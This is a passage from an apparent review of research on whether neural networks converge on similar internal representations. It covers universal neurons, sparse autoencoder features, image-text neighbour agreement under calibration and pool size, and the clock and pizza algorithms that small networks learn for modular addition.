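Most units in the later layers had no match, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights. Li and colleagues suggest one reason. Suppose one network uses six units to cover the variation among human faces, and another uses five. If each unit may have only one partner, five of the six will have reasonable matches, and the sixth will be paired with a nearly unrelated unit.

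Matching can fail even when the numbers are equal. Suppose four properties of the input, $s_1$ to $s_4$, vary independently and by the same amount. Network A has one unit for each property. Network B has four units that mix them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
b_1&=\tfrac12(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4), & b_2&=\tfrac12(s_1+s_2-s_3-s_4),\\
b_3&=\tfrac12(s_1-s_2+s_3-s_4), & b_4&=\tfrac12(s_1-s_2-s_3+s_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

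Every unit in B has a correlation of exactly ½ or −½ with every unit in A, so no unit has a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Yet the two layers hold the same information, since $s_1=\tfrac12(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4)$ and similar sums give the other three. B is a rotation of A, so the linear CKA between them is 1. The two sets of units span the same *subspace*, the set of all patterns made by adding units in different proportions, but with different axes.

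Many units match across networks, but hardly any would if the choice of axes were completely arbitrary. They probably match because a network applies its nonlinear rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) to each unit separately. The effect of that rule depends on the choice of axes, so training can favour some axes over others.

Li and colleagues tested the subspace explanation by predicting each unit in one network from as few units as possible in the other. In the first layer, about five units were enough on average to predict each unit nearly as well as the full set could, and in the second layer two or three were enough. In the third, fourth and fifth layers, prediction was poor even when the map could use every unit, and they couldn't explain why. Later stitching results may partly explain this. Li and colleagues' map had to reproduce all of a layer's activity, while Bansal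 and colleagues' map had to provide only enough for the rest of the network to perform the task. Deep layers may therefore share the information the task uses and differ in the rest.

Other early work on vision models searched for units that do recur. By 2020, Olah and colleagues had found their curve detectors in four architectures. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues identified "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Huh and colleagues describe these neurons as a common dictionary that the models learned independently. These findings show that some units recur across architectures, but not how typical those units are.

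Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the proportion in language models. They compared five GPT-2 models of each of two sizes that differed only in their random starting weights, and recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens of text. They chose the same architecture and data on purpose, to get a rough upper bound on what one could expect after larger changes. For neuron $i$ in the first model, they computed an *excess correlation*

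$$
\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big),
$$

where $M$ is the set of the other four models and $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$. The second term, with the bar, is the same quantity after a random, approximate rotation of each layer of model $m$. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

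In the larger GPT-2 model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, passed the test for universality. The share was 4.16 per cent in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. The larger GPT-2 therefore had a smaller share of universal neurons than the smaller one, contrary to what one might expect at the level of individual neurons if models simply grow more alike with size.

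The small share of universal neurons shows that training rarely picks out the same individual neurons. It does not mean that the networks are 95 to 99 per cent different, because subtracting the rotated baseline removes any agreement that would survive a change of axes. In the four-property example, A and B share everything except their axes, yet the excess correlation would be close to zero. The figures therefore do not measure how much the layers share as a whole.

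The neurons that do recur are distinctive in that they are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Some respond to a particular letter, others to a comma in the previous token, and others to medical text. One makes the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, the range of most years in ordinary text. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models generally has a good match in all of them.

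In follow-up work, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined when universal neurons appear and how much they matter, using five small GPT-2 models at three points in training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 per cent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 per cent after 300,000, and more than 80 per cent of those universal at one point remained so at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps it was 11.33 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with a threshold of 0.6, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled.

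Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Setting all the other neurons to zero, more than 90% of the total, changed the predictions very little. If this is right, counting universal neurons badly understates how much of their computation the models share. But it would be surprising if a language model needed so few of its neurons, and the result needs independent replication. The effect was far larger in the first layer than in later ones, perhaps because damage there passes through every layer above it.

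### Features in language models

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so comparing neurons one by one can miss a feature that both models have. Researchers now try to separate such mixtures with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network trained on the activity of one layer. It learns a dictionary of directions $e_1,\dots,e_F$, usually many more than the layer has units, and rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

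$$
h\approx\sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i e_i,\qquad\text{with most } z_i=0.
$$

Each direction counts as a feature, and $z_i$ gives how active it is on a particular token.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used these dictionaries to compare pairs of models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the directions $e_i$ of the remaining features to test whether they had the same arrangement in both models, and compared the scores with those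 of random pairings.

Similarity between models was highest in their middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. SVCCA ignores linear stretching, while RSA compares distances between features, so the two feature spaces match much better after a linear map than they do in their distances. Groups of features with related meanings also tended to match. For 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling, but country features in two Gemma models failed the same significance test.

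These scores describe a selected minority of features. After filtering, about 10 to 30 per cent of the feature pairs remained in most comparisons, and 7 per cent in the comparison of two Llama models. Some selection is reasonable, because a feature with no counterpart would otherwise get an arbitrary partner. But the high scores then show only that part of the feature space is shared, and provide little information about the rest. The two models in each comparison also used the same tokenizer (the procedure that splits text into tokens), and most were closely related. Lan and colleagues conclude that the features are "weakly universal", with a notable fraction specific to each dictionary.

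Later work showed that some of this mismatch comes from the autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the same GPT-2 model, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had learned a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Many features appeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. A comparison between two language models will therefore include some mismatches caused by the autoencoders' random seeds.

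Removing a set of features that failed to reappear harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. These unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words, while stable features more often captured phrases and broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from one run together span much the same subspace as those from another. As in the four-property example, different dictionaries have different axes for the same region. The overlap is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the subspaces have an effective dimension of around 60 per cent of the whole space, and any two regions that large must overlap considerably.

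The features a sparse autoencoder learns also vary considerably with its training text, though less than principal components do. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 25 to 57 per cent of their directions under a strict matching rule. Principal components, the standard alternative, shared at most 15 per cent.

A different approach is to learn one dictionary for several models at once. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses learned adapters to translate each language model's activity into a common space, then applies a single autoencoder with 32,768 features there. For each input, the autoencoder keeps the 32 most active features. Between any two of the four models used in training, the overlap between these sets (the number of features in both divided by the number in either) was 0.59 to 0.61, which corresponds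 to about 24 of the 32 features being shared. Pairs that included OLMo, a model the autoencoder had not trained on, had equally high overlap. The agreement is high for such a large dictionary, but because the adapters are there to bring the models into a common space, they may create some of it, as a flexible stitching map may.

Barez and colleagues judge in their survey that recurring features and circuits support weak universality, but that strong universality has less support because much of its evidence comes from similarity scores that recent studies found fragile. The results on sparse features fit this judgement, but they also suggest that part of the apparent lack of strong universality comes from how researchers choose the axes. Subspace agreement falls between the two forms because it requires more than a shared principle but less than the same list of features.

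Large-scale organization seems more stable than the features themselves. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of how small language models respond to different kinds of token throughout training. Models with different starting weights produced maps with very similar overall shapes, though details differed for reasons the researchers did not trace.

### Translating between models without matched examples

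Every comparison so far pairs the two networks' activity input by input, and the most successful ones also fit a map to those pairs. The fitted map is not always necessary. Huh and colleagues describe 2022 work in which Moschella and colleagues used the similarities between inputs to connect text models. An encoder trained in one language, such as English, could then work with a decoder trained in another, such as French, with no stitching layer to train.

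Text embedding models turn a passage of text into a single vector. In 2025 Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which translates vectors from one such model to another without ever being given vectors for the same passage from both. It has to rely instead on the overall shapes of the two clouds of points that the vectors form. The shapes must be similar, and irregular enough that only one way of laying one cloud over the other fits well, since two featureless round clouds would match in every orientation. Success is therefore stronger evidence of shared geometry than a good score from a map fitted to known pairs, although the models may share that geometry because they trained on similar text.

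### Models that predict the effects of actions

Most of this evidence concerns networks that classify pictures or predict text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied *world models*, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Each model combined a frozen image encoder, which turned each frame into a set of vectors, with a six-layer predictor, which learned to produce the vectors for the next frame. Every model used the same predictor design, but the encoders came from four families: DINOv2 (in four sizes), SigLIP and MAE, which are transformers, and ResNet, which is a convolutional network. The researchers trained a predictor for each encoder in five simulated environments, including mazes, pushing tasks and a rope.

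The predictor for the smallest DINOv2 encoder served as the reference because it planned best overall, and similarity was measured by how many nearest neighbours the other predictors shared with it. The predictors for SigLIP and MAE became clearly more similar to the reference over ten epochs (passes through the training data). Learning the dynamics seems to have produced some of this agreement, rather than all of it being inherited from similarities between the encoders. Similarity between models was usually lower in the predictors after one epoch than in the encoders' outputs, but it often rose again as training continued, without the predictors generally becoming more like their own encoders.

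The ResNet-based predictor's representations remained unlike the reference's. The researchers attribute this to architecture, but the model was also the worst planner in most of the environments, so poor performance might explain the difference. Results from one maze, PointMaze, count against that explanation. The ResNet model succeeded in 76 per cent of trials there, slightly more than the three larger DINOv2 models at 72 to 74 per cent, even though their representations were much closer to the reference's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the DINOv2 encoders belong to the same family as the reference, but it shows that models can perform similarly with different representations.

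Longer training didn't steadily increase the agreement either. When training continued to about 50 epochs, similarity rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and environment, though the ResNet model remained the outlier.

They also stitched predictors together after the third layer and measured how often the hybrid reached its goal in PointMaze and in a second navigation task, Wall:

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
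|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded every time in PointMaze and in 90 and 86 per cent of trials in Wall. Their hybrids lost relatively little in the first task and about a quarter or more of their success in the second. The researchers joined the halves with small nonlinear networks, which are more flexible than the linear maps Bansal and colleagues used. This makes the successes weaker evidence of a shared representation, but it makes the failures more informative. The MAE model alone solved Wall more than half the time, but its early layers were almost useless to the other two models. The researchers attribute this to its weaker planning, which leaves the later layers without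 information they need. Small errors then accumulate because the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

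## Convergence between image and text models

In almost all the comparisons so far, both networks received the same kind of input. Image models instead receive pixels while language models receive tokens, and their training objectives usually differ too. If their representations still resemble each other, the reason is unlikely to be a shared task, at least in the narrow sense of one mapping that both must learn. The resemblance would fit the bolder claim of Huh and colleagues that networks converge because their data come from the same world. Comparisons between image and text models have therefore become the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the focus of its critics.

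Some earlier evidence came from stitching. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combination answered questions about pictures and wrote captions well. But they had trained the map for that purpose, and a language model may do well with only a rough indication of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues compared the two kinds of model without fitting any map.

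### The experiment with 1,024 captioned images

They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with its caption, and proceeded as follows for each pair of models:

1. Run every image through the vision model and every caption through the language model.
2. Record one vector per item at each layer. For images this is the class token, a position that vision transformers use to summarize the whole picture. For captions it is the average over all the tokens.
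3. Cut off unusually large values and scale every vector to length one.
4. Find each image's ten nearest images, using only the vision model, and each caption's ten nearest captions, using only the language model.
5. Compute the average share of these neighbours that belong to the same pairs.
6. Repeat this for every combination of layers and report the highest score.

Suppose the first pair is a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption. If the photograph's ten neighbours include images 80 and 413, the caption's ten neighbours include captions 80 and 413, and the other eight differ, this pair scores 0.2.

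The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models were transformers trained in several ways, including labelling photographs, filling in hidden patches (MAE) and learning from unlabelled images (DINOv2). Huh and colleagues rated each language model by how compactly it could encode ordinary web text, which measures how well it predicts that text. Language models that predicted the text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models.

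However, the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

The highest scores came from CLIP, which learns from images together with their captions and so isn't a pure image model. After further training to classify ImageNet photographs, CLIP agreed less with the language models. This is a small piece of evidence for the contrast half of the test, since training on a new objective moved CLIP's representation away from the one it supposedly shared with the language models.

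Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how different an orange is from Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, the trend became clearer. Their reason for switching to a local measure is sensible, but the switch narrows the claim to which things the models place close together.

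### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with null calibration, which corrects each score for the agreement expected by chance. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 captioned images. The widest layers had eight times as many units as images, a ratio at which unrelated layers can get a high CKA score.

Without calibration, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, much as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Most of this trend disappeared after calibration, while the neighbour score's trend hardly changed:

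| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual 10-nearest-neighbour | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in CKA became much weaker but did not vanish, since a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. Gröger and colleagues also used CKA with a narrow RBF kernel to test whether the distances between neighbours are similar across models, and found no similarity after calibration. The models seem to have similar sets of neighbours for each item, but not at similar distances.

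Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is logically weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and say the key open question is why only neighbourhoods should converge.

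### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned whether these neighbourhoods are local. In a collection of about a thousand Wikipedia images, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles as possible neighbours. A vision model and a language model will both pick them, if only because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions that name the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they come from different image-caption pairs.

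The team tested this with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA by enlarging the pool of possible neighbours from the original 1,024 pairs to 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Even 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level, which is below one in a million for a pool of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that being far above chance isn't enough, because identical representations would have the same neighbours in a pool of any size.

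When they instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the pool as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the pool grew. One per cent is about ten items in the original pool, the number Huh and colleagues used, and 150,000 in the largest.

The same two models can produce both results. Suppose a pool contains 1,100 captioned photographs, 11 for each of 100 subjects. Two models place items on the same subject closer together than items on different subjects, but their arrangements within each subject are unrelated. In both models, each item's ten nearest neighbours are then the ten others on its subject, so the score is a perfect 1.

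If the pool is a thousand times larger, with 11,000 items per subject, each model picks ten neighbours from the 10,999 others on the subject. The two models arrange items within a subject in unrelated ways, so the expected score is 10/10,999, or about 0.0009. If we instead count the nearest 1 per cent of the pool, both models include the whole subject and the score is again almost 1. The models are the same in each case. With the small pool, comparing ten neighbours only tested whether the models sort items by subject.

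Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the agreement that survived calibration was about the nearest 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues regard this as agreement about broad categories. In a pool of a million, the trend with language-model quality also disappeared with ten neighbours but returned with the nearest 1 per cent. The Aristotelian hypothesis may hold for these broad neighbourhoods, but the evidence doesn't extend it to fine ones.

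Perhaps any two models would agree less in a larger pool, since there are more ways to disagree. Koepke and colleagues checked this with pairs of models that take the same input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest caption 59 to 62 per cent of the time as the pool grew to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the nearest image 35 to 45 per cent of the time. These are easy comparisons, because each pair comes from one family. DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different families, agreed less, but their agreement fell much less than that between an image model and a language model. Agreement within a modality fell by at most a factor of two, whereas agreement between modalities fell by a factor of about 50.

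The fall also appeared with larger models, with other families of vision and language models, and when the researchers reselected the best layers for each pool size, so it is unlikely to depend on the pair of models they started with.

Broad agreement may also be enough to explain how Schnaus and colleagues matched images to text "blind" in 2025, without any known pairs to learn from. Like vec2vec's translation of text embeddings, blind matching has to rely on the shapes of the two sets of points. But Koepke and colleagues point out that the experiments used restricted collections such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which cover 100 categories each, and argue that such results do not scale to realistic collections of images and text. Matching a hundred well-separated categories requires much less shared detail than matching individual photographs.

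### Captions that leave things out

Some of the disagreement between image and language models could come from information missing from the text, even if both kinds of model would represent the same information in the same way. Two image models in a control comparison receive the same photograph, whereas a language model receives only a written description of it, and a Wikipedia caption may be as short as "Town hall".

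Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether more detailed captions increase agreement between image and text models. They took images with very detailed descriptions, had a language model summarize each description to various lengths, and found that longer captions gave higher scores. They suggest that when one input carries less information than the other, agreement can rise only to a limit set by the information they share.

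Koepke and colleagues tested how much of the gap better captions can close. They had Gemini, a model that accepts both images and text, describe a million Wikipedia images in about 480 words each. The neighbour scores were higher than with the original captions, but they still fell as the pool grew. On the original 1,024 images, longer captions raised calibrated RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and calibrated CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little further gain after about 250 words. Language models given these captions had RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 with one another.

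The original captions were poor enough to lower even the agreement between language models, to 0.75 for one pair from different families. Earlier studies that used these captions, including the one by Gröger and colleagues, therefore probably underestimated how similar image and text models are. A calibrated CKA of 0.82 also shows that the models can share a good deal of global structure, but calibration removed most of the evidence that this structure becomes more similar as language models improve.

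### When one image has many captions

The original experiment pairs each image with exactly one caption, and the theory behind the Platonic hypothesis makes the same assumption. But people can describe one picture in many ways, and one caption can fit many pictures. In the Wikipedia data that Koepke and colleagues examined, about a quarter of the images had more than one caption, and 7 per cent of the captions belonged to more than one image.

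The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as more generated images were added per caption, up to 12. Adding generated captions per image, up to 11, lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. The score also fell with real Wikipedia images and captions, which had up to five matches each.

Koepke and colleagues attribute this to the measure rather than to a lack of convergence. If a caption has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of one image are likely to be the other 11. The language model has only one copy of the caption, so the caption's nearest neighbours must be captions of something else. This mismatch lowers the score even if the two models organize the material in the same way. RSA and CKA scores computed on the same vectors barely changed.

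The result is also a reason for caution about the pool-size experiment, because the neighbour score can fall tenfold while the overall geometry remains equally similar. But the controls within one modality make the pool-size result more convincing, because they show that two models can agree on fine neighbourhoods in a crowded pool if they share the finer structure.

### How similar two models of one modality are

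Since even two good image models don't agree perfectly, 1 is an unrealistic standard for an image model and a language model. Koepke and colleagues measured a more useful one on ImageNet photographs with detailed generated captions. They asked how closely the cross-modal scores approached those of two vision models:

| What the score compares | Image–text agreement as a share of agreement between vision models |
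|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Order of all distances (RSA) | 51–58% |
| Order of distances within each class (RSA) | 77–85% |

When the photographs in each class were averaged to compare whole classes, the RSA between modalities was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on the coarse layout and differ in the fine structure. The RSA figures give this only limited support. Agreement reaches 77 to 85 per cent of the standard within classes and about 84 per cent (0.79/0.94) between classes, so by this measure the shortfall is similar at both levels.

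Their analysis of principal components gives better support. They rebuilt each representation from only its largest components and recomputed RSA as they added more. The agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision models or two language models, adding components lowered the agreement by at most 0.02. Each model's distances kept approaching its own full arrangement as the smaller components were added, so those components weren't just noise. Averaging the photographs in each class removed most of the decline, which suggests that much of the disagreement concerns individual photographs.

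Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, also looked for the part of the representation that images and text share. They found that about 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the neighbour agreement, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. Much stronger compression destroyed the agreement. This is consistent with the peak at three components, because putting all distances in roughly the right order is easier than picking the right ten neighbours from a thousand.

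Agreement between image and text models was concentrated in later layers. On the Wikipedia data, the best match between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, with a score of 0.143. Two vision models reached 0.538 on the same images. With better captions, from the COCO and DOCCI collections, image and text models scored above 0.3, still well below the score of about 0.5 for models of the same modality.

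These comparisons partly answer the question Huh and colleagues left open about their score of 0.16. Poor captions account for some of the gap between that score and 1, and some of it also appears between two models given the same pictures. A substantial gap remains after allowing for both.

Herbst and colleagues also compared these scores with those of models that had learned from images and captions together. Surprisingly, separately trained image and text models shared more neighbours than the image and text halves of CLIP or of SigLIP 2, a similar model. This is possible because CLIP's training rewards placing an image near its own caption and away from other captions, but doesn't directly reward matching the image's nearest images to the caption's nearest captions. A newer joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored higher than the separate models, so joint training doesn't always produce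 a low score.

### Does agreement still rise with capability?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts a direction of change, so the present level of agreement matters less to it than whether better models agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, comprising 19 that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 others, most of them newer. They fitted a straight line to the first group, predicting each model's agreement with DINOv2 from its performance on a benchmark, and then measured how well the line predicted the second group:

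$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ is a new model's actual alignment score, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar a$ is the average score of the new models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the line does worse than predicting the average for every new model.

The old trend partly continued on two benchmarks close to ordinary language modelling, with values of 0.30 for HellaSwag and 0.49 for Wikitext. The values were negative on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, from −0.58 for the ARC Challenge science questions to −1.75 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models that outperformed the best of the originals on these four tests generally did not match DINOv2 more closely. Excluding models with additional training to follow instructions or to reason did not change this conclusion.

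A negative value shows that the old line doesn't fit the new models, but agreement among them could still be rising at a slower rate. Koepke and colleagues therefore also fitted flexible curves to calibrated RSA and CKA scores, and the curves flattened over the range of the newer models. But they used only four sizes of DINOv2 as vision models, so their results don't show what would happen if the vision models improved too.

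These tests also complicate the contrast that Gröger and colleagues drew between local and global measures. Calibrated RSA is a global measure because it uses all the distances, yet it still rose clearly with performance among the 19 original models. The fit on Wikitext had an $R^2$ of 0.69, almost as high as the 0.73 for the neighbour score. The newer models didn't continue this trend.

Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions were hiding the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, again using ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, and calculated the correlation between agreement and performance on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects:

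| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia: short, noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI: summarized to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| DOCCI: long, written by people | 0.66 |

With the full DOCCI captions, the correlation was higher for the ARC Challenge, at 0.73, and calibration didn't change either DOCCI result. There was no significant correlation for GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that exam and science questions draw on knowledge about the world that images also contain, whereas arithmetic depends on it less. If so, we shouldn't expect agreement with vision models to rise with every kind of capability.

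They conclude that the trend persists when captions are clean and informative. The summaries, a tenth as long as the full captions, gave nearly the same correlation, so length isn't the main factor. But DOCCI's photographs also differ from those in the Wikipedia collection, which might account for part of the difference. A cleaner test would keep the Wikipedia images, replace their captions and recalculate the correlation.

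The two teams also asked slightly different questions. Koepke and colleagues asked whether newer models continue the trend set by older ones, while Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across a range of models that includes older and weaker ones such as BLOOMZ. Both results would be correct if agreement rose from weak models to good ones and then leveled off. Many of the 21 models also come from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated models would.

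### Video and sound

There is less evidence from other modalities. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a model that learns from video. As with still images, calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. The neighbour score rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models seem to have limited the agreement, however good the language model was.

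Koepke and colleagues found that better language models were also more similar to a different video model, but the trend was weaker, and they found no trend with a model of sound. In both cases, agreement on ten neighbours fell as the pool grew to 100,000, while agreement on the nearest 1 per cent was stable. The captions for the sounds were very brief, which may explain the missing trend. The pattern for large pools therefore extends beyond still images, but it is less clear whether language models become more similar to models of video and sound as they improve.

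### What the researchers still dispute

All four teams find that image and text models agree far more than expected by chance on which items in a set of about a thousand are close together. They also find that this agreement rose with capability among the earlier language models. None claims that present models have the same representation, and Huh and colleagues describe their results as showing similar rather than identical representations.

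Researchers disagree about what counts as convergence. Koepke and colleagues hold that two models converge on the same representation only if they also agree on fine distinctions, and their results with large pools and detailed captions are evidence against such convergence in current models. A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that the hypothesis is about where models are heading, and that they may share broad categories before details. Supporting that reply would require evidence that agreement on details is growing, but in the pool of a million images, it did not grow with the quality of the language model.

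Researchers also disagree about whether even the broad agreement between image and text models is still rising. The DOCCI results suggest that it may be, but they used only 1,024 pairs at a time, so they provide little evidence about fine distinctions. Settling both questions would require improving the image and language models together, giving the language models detailed captions, and looking at a few nearest neighbours in a very large pool.

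## Small tasks where the learned algorithm can be read

Alignment scores don't show which steps produced a network's activity. To compare those steps, researchers train small networks on mathematical tasks and work out how the networks solve them. They can run such a network on every possible input, and they know the mathematics well enough to recognize the method it uses. They can also remove a part that should be essential if their explanation is right and check whether the network fails.

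The most studied task is addition modulo $n$, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, $n=12$, so 7 + 8 = 3. If networks solve even this task in several ways, that is some evidence against strong universality, although a harder task might allow fewer solutions.

### Two ways to add on a dial

The *clock* method places each number on a clock face, at 30 degrees per hour, and adds the angles. To add 7 and 8, it sums 210 and 240 degrees to get 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

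In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the *pizza* method, which they discovered in trained networks. It starts from the midpoint between the two points. For 7 and 8 on a dial of radius 1, the midpoint lies at 225 degrees, at a distance of cos 15°, or about 0.97, from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock again. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the dial into slices.

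| Inputs | Angles | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 210°, 240° | 225° | 0.97 | 90° | 3 |
| 2 and 11 | 60°, 330° | 15° | 0.71 | 30° | 1 |
| 1 and 8 | 30°, 240° | 315° | 0.26 | 270° | 9 |
| 1 and 7 | 30°, 210° | none | 0 | none | undecided |

The pizza method weakens as the inputs approach opposite sides of the dial. Their midpoint then lies near the centre, where a little noise can change its angle a lot. The method fails for exactly opposite inputs, because 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre but have different answers.

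A network gives every possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two methods produce these scores:

$$
\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad
\text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{n}.
$$

The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, the number of places on the dial that each step of 1 covers. An ordinary clock has $k=1$. Both scores peak at the right answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre. A pizza network's confidence should therefore vary with the difference between the inputs, whereas a clock network's should not.

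The methods also require different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units produce easily. One unit outputs $x$ when it is positive, another outputs $-x$ when that is positive, and their sum is $|x|$. Absolute values are enough to approximately double an angle, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

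### The first full reading

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer added modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs and started to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as *grokking*. Networks trained without a penalty on large weights or some similar pressure never reached this second stage. The training examples were thus compatible with both a memorized table and a general method, and the training procedure affected which one the network ended with.

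The general method was the clock, which the network ran at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would leave little room for error. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the next number along scores 0.998. Adding the scores for all five frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer 5 and the next number about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except these frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently noise. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five clock formulas also lowered the loss. These tests are strong evidence that the network's output has the form the clock predicts, but weaker evidence about the intermediate steps, which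 were later disputed.

### The same method with different parts

Addition modulo $n$ is an example of a *group*, a set of things with a rule for combining any two into a third, subject to a few conditions. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another gives a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks trained to combine elements of a group do it the same way for every group.

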